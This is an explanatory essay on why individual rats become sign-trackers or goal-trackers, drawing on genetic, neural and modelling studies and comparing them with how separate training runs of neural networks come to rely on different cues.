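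The form of the cue matters with food as well. In *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus* (2014), Meyer, Cogan and Robinson trained 47 rats with the lever in the usual way, then for five days played an eight-second tone before each pellet. Every rat went to the cup when it heard the tone, including the 29 that had been sign-trackers with the lever. The PavCA score did not correlate with the number of cup entries during the tone (r = -0.06), and sign-trackers and goal-trackers worked equally hard to hear the tone. With only 47 rats, seven of them goal-trackers, the experiment could have missed a modest relationship, but not one as strong as the correlations of about 0.6 for the lever.

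In a second group of rats, Meyer, Cogan and Robinson played the tone and extended the lever together. The rats still divided into those that went to the lever and those that went to the cup. When the rats could later work for each cue separately, sign-trackers worked harder than goal-trackers for the lever but not for the tone. So cues do appeal to goal-trackers, which find the tone as rewarding as sign-trackers do.

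A rat can sign-track to one lever and goal-track to another when the levers signal different rewards. In *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats*, one lever came before food pellets and the other before sucrose, in the same chamber and with the same cup. A rat's class on one lever was unrelated to its class on the other. When Iliescu and colleagues paired both levers with the same reward, presses on the two levers correlated at 0.74 and cup entries at 0.94. Those correlations are somewhat inflated, because half the rats had pellets and half had sucrose, and pellets produced more of both responses on both levers. The contrast still suggests that a rat's preference for the lever or the cup depends on how much it values the particular reward.

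Rats and networks match relatively closely in how far individual differences carry over from one test to another. A BERT model's score on one probe predicted its score on another only when the two probes had something obvious in common, and the maze agents showed the same pattern. Similarly, a rat's preference for sign-tracking or goal-tracking carries over well to a new task with the same lever, but poorly or not at all when the cue is a tone or a textured floor.

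### Two processes in every rat

Iliescu and colleagues tested whether sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn in different ways. Earlier research had found that lever pressing in sign-trackers faded more slowly than cup-visiting in goal-trackers once the food stopped. This could be because sign-trackers are generally slower to adjust, or because lever pressing is slower to adjust in any rat. The earlier research couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it reported only the favoured response of each class.

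Iliescu and colleagues recorded sign-tracking and goal-tracking responses in both classes of rat. In the first experiment, 16 female rats had 12 days of training in which one lever always came before a pellet and a second lever never did. The team then split the rats into eight sign-trackers and eight goal-trackers and swapped the levers for the next 12 days, so that only the second one came before food. If the speed of change depended on the class of rat, both responses should have changed quickly in goal-trackers and slowly in sign-trackers.

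How quickly behaviour changed after the swap depended on the response. Over the first two days, lever pressing hardly changed in either class, and the rats kept favouring the lever that no longer signalled food. Cup visits changed at once. Goal-trackers visited the cup much less when the old lever appeared, and both classes visited it more when the new one did. A rat's presses on the old lever before the swap predicted its presses just afterwards (r = 0.83), but its cup entries before the swap did not predict those just afterwards (r = -0.24). Lever pressing adjusted more slowly, over the remaining days, and most clearly in the sign-trackers.

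In the second experiment, which used 32 male rats of another strain, both levers came before pellets for some rats and before sucrose for the others. The team then swapped the rewards. Cup entries again changed immediately, falling in rats switched from pellets to sucrose and rising in rats switched from sucrose to pellets, while lever pressing stayed nearly the same in both classes.

This is fairly good evidence, since the pattern appeared with two kinds of change, in two strains and in both sexes. However, the groups were small, and goal-trackers press so little that their pressing has less room to fall. Another weakness of the second experiment is that, before the exchange, the rats had two sessions in which they collected the new reward from the cup with no levers present. This may have made them more likely to visit the cup afterwards.

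Iliescu and colleagues conclude that two processes run in parallel in every rat. In one, the lever makes the rat expect food, so it goes to the cup. In the other, the lever directly triggers an action towards itself, much as a habit would. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers differ in how much weight each process has. This also explains the intermediate rats, if the balance between the two processes can take any value.

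The colour-maze agents seem to be similar mixtures, using the red and green channels in different proportions. The coin-game agents may be another parallel, since their actor and critic followed different cues within a single network. But researchers inferred the colour channels from the agents' choices. They haven't shown that two separate processes in the agents learn at different speeds, whereas the reversal experiment did show this in rats.

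### Rats on video

Most of these studies count a lever contact only when the lever moves. Townsend and Smith (2025), in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization*, filmed 40 rats to look for behavior that this method misses. After 12 training sessions, a scorer who didn't know the rats' PavCA scores reviewed ten trials per rat and noted, for each second, whether the rat was biting, grabbing, touching, sniffing or facing the lever, attending to the cup, or doing something else.

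Most of the rats classed as intermediates by the index directed their behaviour mainly at the lever and paid little attention to the cup. Some bit and grabbed the lever as fiercely as the rats classed as sign-trackers did, but didn't move it far enough to register as a press. One rat hardly pressed the lever and never entered the cup, so it seemed to have learned nothing, but video showed it sniffing, watching and lightly touching the lever. The correlation between the share of a rat's behaviour directed at the lever and its rate of pressing was only 0.40.

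Sign-trackers differ among themselves. Sniffing, watching and light touching tended to occur together, while biting, grabbing and heavy contact formed a second, looser group, so there may be a gentle style and a forceful one. The index used to classify rats can exaggerate the two peaks, but it can also misclassify gentle sign-trackers as intermediates. Townsend and Smith propose calling a rat a sign-tracker if at least 75 per cent of its behaviour is directed at the cue. However, they chose conditions likely to produce sign-trackers, so a smaller share of intermediates may be misclassified in other laboratories.

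The films mattered most when the reward rules changed. Moving the lever now cancelled the pellet for half of the rats, while the other half stopped getting pellets. Lever presses fell by about the same amount in both groups over five sessions, so anyone relying on the counters would have concluded that both were giving up sign-tracking.

By the end, the rats whose pellets had stopped mostly ignored the lever. Most of those that could lose a pellet by pressing stayed with the lever for at least 80 per cent of the time. They bit and grabbed it less, and sniffed and watched it more, so they lost fewer pellets without losing interest in the cue. They still pressed it on some trials and lost the pellet each time, which makes this procedure closer than the standard one to a network pursuing a proxy in a way that hurts its performance.

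A network's score can hide the same distinction. When Sellam and colleagues trained BERT further on text with many of the gendered pronouns swapped, its measured bias fell by more than a third. The score alone can't show whether the network had lost the association between gender and jobs or only expressed it less strongly on that test.

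## Where the differences in rats come from

An ordinary rat experiment has no equivalent of changing only a network's random seed. The rats usually come from a commercial breeder, and they differ in their genes, mothers, cages and handling before the experiment. The more these differences explain a rat's preference for the lever or the cup, the more sign-trackers and goal-trackers resemble networks with different designs rather than networks with the same design and different seeds.

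### Breeders, colonies and genes

Many of the rats in this research are Sprague-Dawleys, an outbred stock that breeders try to keep genetically varied. In *Variation in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Behavior*, Fitzpatrick, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2013) compared 442 Sprague-Dawleys from one supplier, Harlan, with 115 from another, Charles River. All had the usual five days of lever training. By the last two days, the average PavCA score was positive for the Harlan rats and negative for the Charles River rats.

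Colonies of the same company also differed. Two of the Charles River colonies were in the same city, so their rats travelled the same distance to the laboratory, yet rats from one colony tended more towards goal-tracking than rats from the other. The time of year and the experimenter had no detectable effect.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested the DNA of 66 rats from three Harlan colonies and found that the colonies were genetically distinct. The colony that differed most from the others genetically also stood out in its behaviour, but with only three colonies, there was a one-in-three chance of that happening by coincidence. Different staff also handle the animals in each colony, so the researchers could not rule out early experience as a cause of the behavioural differences.

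Gileta, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic characterization of outbred Sprague Dawley rats*, extended the comparison to 4,061 male rats and found the same difference between suppliers. They measured genetic differences with the fixation index, which is 0 when two populations carry the same gene variants in the same proportions and approaches 1 as the populations diverge. The index was about 0.42 between the two suppliers, more than twice the figure for major human lineages, but below 0.03 between groups from the same supplier.

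Gileta and colleagues estimated how far genes explain differences among rats from the same supplier. They used SNP heritability, the share of variation between individuals associated with the common single-letter DNA differences measured in a study. Depending on the measure of behaviour, it was 4 to 11 per cent in the Harlan rats and 4 to 21 per cent in the Charles River rats, and the PavCA index was among the more heritable measures. Even someone who knew the exact effect of every measured variant could therefore predict a rat's score with a correlation of no more than about 0.33 for Harlan rats and 0.46 for Charles River rats.

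The study also found 46 significant associations between places in the genome and behaviour. The team analysed 11 overlapping measures on each of five days, so these associations don't represent 46 separate genes for sign-tracking. When they analysed seven genetically similar groups of rats separately, six associations reached significance, and none appeared in more than one group.

So most of the variation among rats from one supplier has some other source. Part of it may still be genetic, since the method misses rare variants and effects that depend on particular combinations of genes. Measurement error probably explains little of it, because in the experiments of Iliescu and colleagues, a rat's behaviour on one pair of days closely matched its behaviour on the next. That leaves upbringing and chance, which these studies can't separate.

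### Rats whose class is predictable

Selective breeding makes it much easier to predict whether a rat will become a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker. *Genome-wide association study in a rat model of temperament identifies multiple loci* (Chitre, Hebda-Bauer and colleagues, 2023) describes two lines of rats, one bred to explore unfamiliar places a great deal and the other to explore them very little. The high explorers mostly become sign-trackers and the low explorers mostly become goal-trackers, so a researcher can predict a rat's class from its pedigree before it has seen a lever. Two inbred strains, Lewis and Fischer, also differ in sign-tracking.

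*Incentive salience attribution, "sensation-seeking" and "novelty-seeking" are independent traits* reports that sign-tracking and novelty-seeking are unrelated in the genetically mixed stock that King and colleagues also used, so watching one of these rats explore doesn't reveal its class in advance. The two traits may go together in the bred lines only because each line descends from a few ancestors, whose genes for exploring and for sign-tracking happened to be passed down together.

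Chitre, Hebda‐Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic Architecture of Addiction‐Relevant Behaviors in Outbred Sprague–Dawley Rats*, searched for genetic influences on exploration, anxiety and pain sensitivity in 534 to 654 rats, depending on the trait. They didn't measure sign-tracking, and exploration is a poor substitute for it outside the bred lines, which limits how much their results can help explain differences in sign-tracking.

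The bred lines of rats resemble the network designs that McCoy and colleagues described, some of which learned the same rule in every run. A line's shared inheritance changes how likely its rats are to sign-track, much as a network's design changes how likely its runs are to learn a particular rule.

### Conditions that shift the balance

Upbringing and training can also affect how much rats lean towards the lever or the cup. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite evidence that rats separated from their mothers early in life sign-track more as adults. Rats raised in an enriched environment sign-track less than rats raised in isolation.

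Uncertainty about the reward during training pushes rats towards the lever, according to the 2026 review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*. Rats sign-track more when food only sometimes follows the lever than when it always does. Longer gaps between trials also favour the lever, while shorter ones favour the cup, an effect that *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* tries to explain. Experimenters can also choose a cue to get the response they want. In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, Roughley and Killcross (2019) used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a click to produce goal-tracking.

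Like the two settings that Elliott and colleagues varied in their mazes, uncertainty and trial spacing change how common each behaviour is. Rats in the same experiment normally get the same uncertainty and spacing, so these factors can't explain why two of them behave differently.

How much a rat likes the food is a better candidate. In *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats*, Patitucci and colleagues measured this from the length of rats' licking bursts as they drank sucrose. Longer bursts indicate that a rat finds a drink more palatable. The rats with longer bursts visited the cup more and pressed the lever less. Letting rats drink their fill of sucrose before a test affected their cup visits but not their lever pressing.

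A difference in taste would also explain why a rat could favour the lever when it signalled one food, but the cup when another lever signalled a different food. The evidence that a rat's preferences on the two levers are unrelated is moderate, though. With 32 rats, the final classifications were 4.7 times as likely if the preferences were unrelated as if they were related. The difference in taste would itself need explaining, since one rat's greater liking for sucrose could come from its genes, its earlier meals or chance.

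### Differences in the brain

The best-known physical difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers involves dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal. In both kinds of rat, a cue for food triggers a burst of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. In an experiment that Shelly Flagel and colleagues published in 2011, the cue was a lever. As sign-trackers were trained, their burst at the lever grew and their burst at the food shrank. Neither change occurred in goal-trackers, and the food continued to trigger a burst even though they had learned that the lever predicted it.

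Gillis and Morrison (2019), in *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, found a similar contrast in the firing of individual cells in the same region. Over seven days of training, activity when the food arrived fell only in sign-trackers. At the end of training, though, the cells' response to the cue reflected how vigorously a rat was about to act, regardless of whether it was heading for the lever or the cup. The study had only eight rats, so it is better evidence about how the cells behave than about how much rats differ.

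A later experiment from Morrison's laboratory, described in Neuroscience News' *How Dopamine Shapes Risky Reward Behaviors*, tested whether dopamine causes the difference. The team used light to switch off rats' dopamine cells as food arrived, which prevented the rats from learning to sign-track but had no effect on goal-tracking. Once the team stopped doing this, some of the rats became sign-trackers after a few days. Extra dopamine when the food arrived didn't speed up sign-tracking, so the difference between the two kinds of rat can't simply be that one has more dopamine.

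These dopamine patterns develop as the rats learn, so they don't show how the rats differed beforehand. The rats may already have differed in the sensitivity of a type of dopamine receptor called D2. *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* links greater D2 sensitivity to stronger sign-tracking. An earlier study found more D2 gene activity in goal-trackers, which seems to conflict with this. But the two studies measured different things, and a brain can have many receptors that respond weakly or a few that respond strongly.

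In *The paraventricular thalamus is a critical mediator of top-down control*, Campus and colleagues changed the behaviour of rats that had already finished training. They put an artificial receptor into cells that connect the front of the brain to the paraventricular thalamus, a deeper region that relays signals. A drug then excited these cells in some rats and quietened them in others. Exciting the pathway in sign-trackers made them contact the lever less and visit the cup more. Quietening it in goal-trackers raised their PavCA scores.

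The result is more convincing in sign-trackers than in goal-trackers. The treated and untreated sign-trackers already differed somewhat before they received the drug, but only the treated ones changed afterwards. In goal-trackers, the change came mostly from the response-bias part of the index, and no single measure of lever or cup behaviour differed significantly. The drug had no effect in rats without the artificial receptor.

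Trained rats of either class therefore seem to have learned enough to shift towards the other response, which fits the two parallel processes that Iliescu and colleagues proposed. A rat's class depends partly on the current balance between pathways in its brain. This experiment could not test whether that balance differed between rats before training.

### Starting points and luck in mice

Two experiments followed individual mice from before they had learned anything. In both, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drink by turning a wheel to bring the patch to the centre.

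Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, 2024) first showed mice the patches in a session with no rewards and no way to turn the wheel. Patches on one side of the screen activated the endings of dopamine cells in part of the opposite hemisphere, more strongly in some mice than in others. The mice with stronger responses later learned to rely more on patches on that side. Stimulating those endings when a patch appeared also improved performance on that side compared with the other. A difference in the animals' initial state therefore affected which cue they learned to use, just as starting weights can in a network.

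Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice on an almost identical task, and 30 of them reached at least 70 per cent accuracy. Some learned to respond to patches on both sides, while others learned about only one side. For example, a mouse that learned only about the left might turn the wheel one way when it saw a patch there and the other way when it didn't. Both strategies gave similar accuracy because at most one patch appeared at a time.

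This is close to underspecification in an animal. On probe trials with no patch, the one-sided mice behaved just as they did when a patch appeared on the side they had not learned about. The mice formed a continuum from one-sided to balanced, much as the maze agents did between the red and green channels.

A mouse's tendency to turn left or right in the first days, before the patches influenced its choices, predicted the strategy it would use weeks later. Liebana and colleagues attribute this tendency partly to an inborn preference, such as handedness, and partly to luck. On trials with no patch, the equipment rewarded half of the turns at random, so some mice happened to get more drinks for turning left. These random rewards are the closest equivalent in these experiments to the order of a network's training data.

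The standard lever procedure allows less of this kind of luck, since every rat gets one pellet after every appearance of the lever. A rat might still happen to face the lever or the cup the first few times the lever slides out, and this could start a habit. None of the rat experiments described here tests that idea.

### Identical genes, different animals

Comparing genetically identical animals raised the same way is the closest animal equivalent to changing only a network's seed. The Amazon molly, an all-female freshwater fish, is well suited to this because its young are clones of their mother. They also need no parental care, so researchers can put each one in its own tank on the day it is born.

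Studies of individual differences in behaviour usually report repeatability, which is the variance between individuals divided by the total variance, including the variation in each individual's behaviour from one test to the next. It is 0 if individuals differ only by chance and 1 if each one always behaves the same way. The reliability calculated from Jordan's results is the same kind of quantity, and it is about 0.05 for the ordinary accuracy of his image classifiers.

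In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) isolated 31 newborn clonal mollies in identical compartments and tested each one four times at seven weeks old. Differences between individuals accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in how far they swam. The fish varied about as much as members of a related non-clonal species. Letting other young mollies live together for their first week or month made no clear difference.

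The differences can last for much of a young fish's life. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 mollies every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. The repeatability of their swimming speed was 0.65 on the first day, and those early differences still predicted their speed at the end. The differences between the fish also grew as they aged. In *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023) followed mollies for 280 days and found consistent differences in the size of their broods and offspring.

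Some of this variation comes from the mothers, however. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, tracked 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks and divided the variation into three parts:

| Behaviour | Between mothers | Between individuals with the same mother | Remaining variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming speed | 66% | 6% | 28% |
| Time near a shelter | 2% | 27% | 71% |

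The mothers belonged to the same clonal line, lived in similar conditions and didn't pass on their swimming habits, so they must have influenced their young in a subtler way, such as through hormones or nutrients in the egg. A mother affects her young much as a shared pretraining seed affects BERT models that are fine-tuned separately.

Gallagher and colleagues also found much lower repeatability in swimming speed, under 0.2 until after the third week. They think their larger sample let them better separate the mother's effect from differences between individuals. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother, but they had only 26 young from eight mothers. Chemical traces of a predator in the water made the fish slower and kept them nearer to shelter, but did not change how much individuals differed.

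The biological example most like a random starting weight comes from fruit flies, where researchers have traced one such difference to the wiring of the brain. The review *What makes each of us unique?* describes a group of 22 to 68 visual cells, each of which connects by chance to one of two brain areas. The wiring can therefore differ between the left and right sides of a fly's brain, and the size of that imbalance determines how the fly steers towards an object. The way a fly steers is stable over time, but its offspring don't inherit it.

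Some individual preferences are less stable. *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* reports that 252 flies, watched for up to 30 days, had preferences for turning left or right that drifted over hours and days.

The source of the chance variation is also hard to identify. Genetically identical flies raised in the same way still prefer different odours, and *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* suggests causes ranging from the random motion of molecules to the exact amount of food in a rearing tube. An experimenter can't hold all of these constant. Jordan's training runs were also sensitive to tiny changes, but an experimenter can repeat a run exactly.

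Inbred mice, which are almost genetically identical, show the same thing. According to *Nonshared environment*, another review, their differences arise almost entirely within litters, so a shared mother and cage explain very little. A more varied home can widen the differences. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) kept 40 genetically identical mice in a large, enriched enclosure for three months. On some measures, these mice came to differ from one another more than mice in standard cages did.

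### Nearly identical mice and a lever

Unlike those animals, the 63 male mice in *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning* (James, Pennington and colleagues, 2015) had to choose between a lever and a food cup. The mice shared most of their genes because they came from engineered lines with the same inbred background. For 15 days, a lever slid out for 20 seconds at a time, and two pellets followed. By the end, 11 mice favoured the lever and 52 favoured the food cup. As in rats, the sign-trackers later worked harder than the goal-trackers just to make the lever appear.

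About half of the mice lacked a receptor that helps dopamine cells fire in bursts. Seven of these 31 became sign-trackers, compared with four of the other 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). This is hard to reconcile with the later experiment in Morrison's laboratory, because other researchers had found that removing the receptor cuts dopamine bursts to about 30 per cent of their normal size. The remaining dopamine may have been enough for sign-tracking, or the mice's brains may have adapted as they grew. The rats in Morrison's experiment could not adapt in this way, because a light switched their dopamine cells off only for a moment.

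The engineered gene, then, does not explain why the mice divided, and the rest of their genes varied little. But the mice lived in groups of two to four, so cage-mates could have influenced one another. The team also classified the mice by whether their scores were above or below zero, so even those with almost no preference were put in one class or the other. And without a group of outbred mice, the team couldn't measure how much ordinary genetic variety would have widened the range of scores.

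Outbred rats have that genetic variety, along with different early lives and chance differences in development. A sample of them is therefore more like a pool of runs in which the design, training settings and seed all vary than like 100 runs of one network. The proportions of sign-trackers and goal-trackers in such a sample can't be compared directly with the proportions of agents that preferred one line or another, because those agents differed only in their seed. A fairer comparison would be to give the standard five days of lever training to a large group of inbred rats from one colony, record each rat's mother and litter, and see how widely their scores still vary.

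## How theory explains individuals in rats and in networks

If a large group of inbred rats still divided between the lever and the food cup, there would be two possible explanations. The rats might have different settings, such as how fast they learn or how strongly one brain system influences their choices, and so reach different results. Or they might all have the same settings, and small accidents early in training might send them in different directions.

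If settings explain why a rat became a sign-tracker, an exact copy of the rat should become one too, whereas if accidents explain it, the copy could just as well become a goal-tracker. Models of sign-tracking mostly rely on settings, but explanations of seed effects have to rely on accidents, because runs of the same network share every setting that the experimenter chooses.

### One number for each rat

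In *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014), Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues attribute the difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers mainly to a single number in their model. Their simulated rat has two learning systems that work side by side.

One system is model-based: it learns which situation each action leads to and where the food arrives, then values each action by looking ahead. A rat has to be at the cup to eat, so this system favours going there as soon as the lever appears, which is the shortest route to the pellet.

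The other system, which Lesaint and colleagues call feature-model-free, doesn't look ahead. It attaches a value V to each feature of the chamber, such as the lever or the cup. After each action, it updates the value of the feature that the rat was dealing with:

V ← V + αδ, where δ = r + γV_next − V.

Here r is any reward the rat has just received, V_next is the value of the best feature available next, γ discounts later rewards, and α is the learning rate. δ is the reward prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the rat expected. The lever appears only when food is on its way, so its value rises. The cup is there all the time, and a rat that checks it between trials finds it empty, which lowers its value. So the lever can end up with a higher value than the cup, even though the food is in the cup.

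The rat's choice depends on a weighted sum of the two systems' outputs:

P = (1 − ω)A + ωV.

A is the model-based advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and differs from rat to rat. The chance of each action is proportional to e^(P/β), so actions with a higher P are more likely, and a larger β makes choices more random.

Suppose that, after training, A is 0 for the cup and −0.2 for the lever, while V is 0.3 for the cup and 0.8 for the lever. These four values are invented, but Lesaint and colleagues used the weights below and a β of 0.09 in one of their simulations. If the rat must choose either the lever or the cup, the results are:

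| Class | ω | P for the lever | P for the cup | Chance of choosing the lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-tracker | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 14% |
| Intermediate | 0.375 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 67% |
| Sign-tracker | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 84% |

In that simulation, the three classes shared every setting except ω. Lesaint and colleagues also fitted each class separately, which matched the rats' behaviour better and gave ω values of 0.048 for goal-trackers, 0.276 for intermediates and 0.499 for sign-trackers. But other settings also differed between these fits, including the learning rate, which was 0.895 for goal-trackers and 0.031 for sign-trackers, so the separate fits can't show that ω is responsible for the differences in behaviour. The simulation with shared settings is better evidence that it is, although it reproduced the rats' behaviour only in outline. Both versions used class averages, so neither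 gives an ω value for any individual rat.

Behaviour alone couldn't establish that these were the right two systems, because three of the four alternative models the team tried also produced sign-trackers and goal-trackers. The fourth combined the model-based system with an ordinary trial-and-error system, which attaches values to whole situations instead of single objects. Both systems converged on the same values and favoured the cup, so changing their relative weights made no difference.

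In a 2011 study, Flagel and colleagues ran a more selective test with flupentixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. They gave it to rats from lines bred for sign-tracking or goal-tracking before each of seven training sessions, and neither kind of rat showed its usual response. In an eighth session without the drug, the goal-trackers went to the cup almost as often as untreated goal-trackers did, but the sign-trackers behaved like untreated rats on their first day.

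In the model, the drug cancels prediction errors, so the feature system learns almost nothing, while the model-based system, which doesn't need prediction errors, still learns where to go. The three remaining alternatives learned entirely from prediction errors and couldn't reproduce the result. The model also explains why the dopamine burst at the food persists in goal-trackers. Each visit to the empty cup between trials lowers the cup's value, so the next pellet is again better than expected.

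The model predicts the effects of drugs less well when they are given after training. When researchers injected flupentixol into the nucleus accumbens of trained rats, sign-tracking fell and goal-tracking stayed about the same. In the simulation, goal-tracking rose. Real rats can do less overall, but the simulated rat must always do something, and going to the cup was the obvious alternative to sign-tracking.

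Lesaint and colleagues don't explain why one rat has a higher ω than another, but they suggest that the connections between brain regions differ in strength from rat to rat. That would fit the experiment by Campus and colleagues in which exciting a pathway to the thalamus moved trained sign-trackers towards the cup.

### Shorter gaps and a second task

The model predicts that longer gaps between trials favour the lever, because they give the rat more chances to find the cup empty, which lowers the cup's value. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*, simulated 20 rats that differed only in ω and trained the same 20 with short and with long gaps. The group came to favour the lever with long gaps and the cup with short ones. An experiment designed to test the prediction had already found this shift in real rats.

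On this account, how a rat is classified depends on the procedure as well as on the rat. A rat with a high ω could be classified as a goal-tracker in a laboratory that uses short gaps and as a sign-tracker in one that uses long gaps. Cinotti and colleagues call such animals "latent" sign-trackers. A rat with a very low ω should go to the cup however long the gap is, because it barely uses the feature values.

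The result supports the feature system but is weak evidence for the mixture, since a rat with only the feature system would show the same shift. Cinotti and colleagues also lacked the raw data from the rat experiment, so they chose the settings for short and long gaps by hand. When the team let the simulated rats change their choice while the lever was out, they visited the cup more in the last four seconds than in the first four. The real rats with short gaps did the opposite, going to the cup first and the lever later.

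In *Reward-Mediated, Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning Mechanisms in Pavlovian and Instrumental Tasks Are Related*, Moin Afshar, Cinotti and colleagues (2023) estimated a separate weight for each of 19 rats. To get stable estimates, they held the other four settings at the group's median values. The weights and the rats' PavCA scores had a correlation of 0.89 in the expected direction.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weight and the score were both calculated from the same 125 trials of lever training. The weight may not be very stable either. Estimates from the last 50 trials correlated at only 0.41 with estimates from all 125 (p = 0.08), even though the 125 included those 50.

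A different task provided a better test. The rats chose between two levers, each of which usually led to its own pair of lighted holes, where a nose poke might earn sweetened milk. On 30 per cent of trials, a lever led to the other lever's holes instead. Suppose a rat presses the left lever, arrives at the right lever's holes and gets milk. A model-free learner will tend to press the left lever again, because reward followed it. A model-based learner will switch to the right lever, because it usually leads to those holes.

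As Moin Afshar and colleagues had expected, rats that sign-tracked more were more model-free in this task. They had also expected goal-trackers to be more model-based, but found no such link. The experiment had little chance of detecting that link, because the sample contained few strong goal-trackers and the feature system on its own described most of the rats better than the full mixture did. Still, it is unusual for a rat's preference for a lever to predict anything about its behaviour with quite different cues. In the much larger study by King and colleagues, for example, the PavCA score didn't predict how rats responded to places where they had received cocaine.

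Schad, Rapp and colleagues also tested this account in 129 men and found different learning signals in the brains of sign-trackers and goal-trackers (*Dissociating neural learning signals in human sign- and goal-trackers*, 2020).

### One process and two saliences

In *Individual variation in the vigor and form of Pavlovian conditioned responses*, Honey, Dwyer and Iliescu argue that a rat needs only one learning process. All three had worked on the lever-swapping experiments that Iliescu and colleagues first explained with two processes. The paper's model, HeiDI, gives each rat two settings between 0 and 1: s_lever, the salience of the lever (how much it stands out to that rat), and s_food, the salience of the food.

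Each pairing strengthens a link from the lever to the food, V, and another from the food back to the lever, W:

change in V = s_lever × (s_food − V)

change in W = s_food × (s_lever − W)

With enough training, V settles at s_food and W settles at s_lever. When the lever appears, the total tendency to respond is V + VW. A share s_lever / (s_lever + V) of this total goes into behaviour directed at the lever, and the rest into behaviour directed at the cup.

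Suppose the food has a salience of 0.5 for two rats, but the lever has a salience of 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. After training, the first rat's total is 0.85, with 0.50 for the lever and 0.35 for the cup. The second rat's total is 0.65, with 0.24 for the lever and 0.41 for the cup. The learned link from lever to food is equally strong in both rats, but the first leans towards sign-tracking and the second towards goal-tracking.

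HeiDI explains some results better than a single weight does. A rat can favour one lever and neglect another that signals a different food, which HeiDI can explain if the two foods differ in salience for that rat. In the model of Lesaint and colleagues, a better-liked food should raise the values in both systems, so it isn't obvious why the rat's preference would change. HeiDI also explains why lever pressing outlasts cup visits when the food stops. V falls while s_lever stays the same, so a larger share of the remaining response goes to the lever, whatever the rat's class.

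If we also assume that the lever's salience fades while it is out, rats should press early in each trial and visit the cup late. Honey and colleagues found this pattern in existing data from both classes. They also acknowledge the conflicting experiment with short gaps, in which rats went to the cup first.

Under HeiDI's equations, V is near zero early in training, so the response should be weak and directed almost entirely at the lever. However, most of the Michigan rats favoured the cup on their first day. This may be because they had already practised collecting pellets, but HeiDI needs an addition to account for it.

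Most of the support for HeiDI concerns the salience of the food. Honey and colleagues had no direct evidence that rats that find the lever more salient sign-track more, and they say they don't know why salience would differ between rats. Like ω, the two saliences describe the difference between individuals without explaining where it came from. Measuring each rat's response to the lever before training would at least show whether the rats already differed.

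### Two identical features

Runs of one network don't differ in any such settings, but a short calculation shows how they can still come to rely on different cues.

One example is a network that should output 1 whenever two features are present. The features always occur together in training, like the cheese and the corner. The output is w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the network's overall weights on the features. Any two weights that add up to 1 solve the task perfectly, so the network could rely entirely on the first feature, entirely on the second, or on any mixture.

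In a network with several layers, a signal passes through one weight after another, and these multiply. If the weight for feature i is a_i in each of L layers, then w_i = a_i^L. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent, which changes each adjustable number in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. With a loss of ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)² and very small steps, each number grows at the rate

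da_i/dt = (1 − w₁ − w₂) × L × a_i^(L−1).

The part in brackets is the remaining error, which is the same for both features. Dividing one feature's equation by the other's removes it:

da₁/da₂ = (a₁/a₂)^(L−1).

Integrating this gives a quantity that stays constant throughout training. It depends on the number of layers, and together with the target it fixes where the run will end. Suppose that chance gives feature 1 a starting value of 0.02 and feature 2 a starting value of 0.01:

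| Layers (L) | What stays constant | Value at the start | Final weights, as percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ − a₂ | 0.01 | 50.5 and 49.5 |
| 2 | a₁ / a₂ | 2 | 80 and 20 |
| 3 | 1/a₂ − 1/a₁ | 50 | nearly 100 and 0 |

With one layer, both numbers grow at the same speed, so a gap of 0.01 stays 0.01 and hardly matters by the end. With two layers, each number grows in proportion to its size, so the first stays twice as large as the second. Its final weight is four times as large, because the weight is the square of the number.

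With three layers, growth is proportional to the square of a number's size, so the ratio of the larger number to the smaller increases. When a₁ reaches 1, 1/a₂ must be 51, so a₂ is about 0.02 and w₂ is less than a hundred-thousandth. The first feature then accounts for the whole target and no error remains, so the second feature stops growing, although it would have solved the task just as well given more time.

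The same head start therefore produces different populations depending on the number of layers. Suppose many runs have starting values drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.02. With one layer, all the runs would rely on the two features almost equally. With two layers, the split between the features would vary continuously across runs, from 80/20 to 20/80. With three layers, about 95 per cent of the runs would put at least nine-tenths of their weight on one feature, so a researcher would see two types of network even though the starting values did not fall into two groups.

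The three-layer runs would also look separate by the test Juneja and colleagues applied to BERT, because the loss rises along the line between a network that uses only feature 1 and one that uses only feature 2. Halfway along that line, both numbers are 0.5 and the output is 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 0.25 instead of 1.

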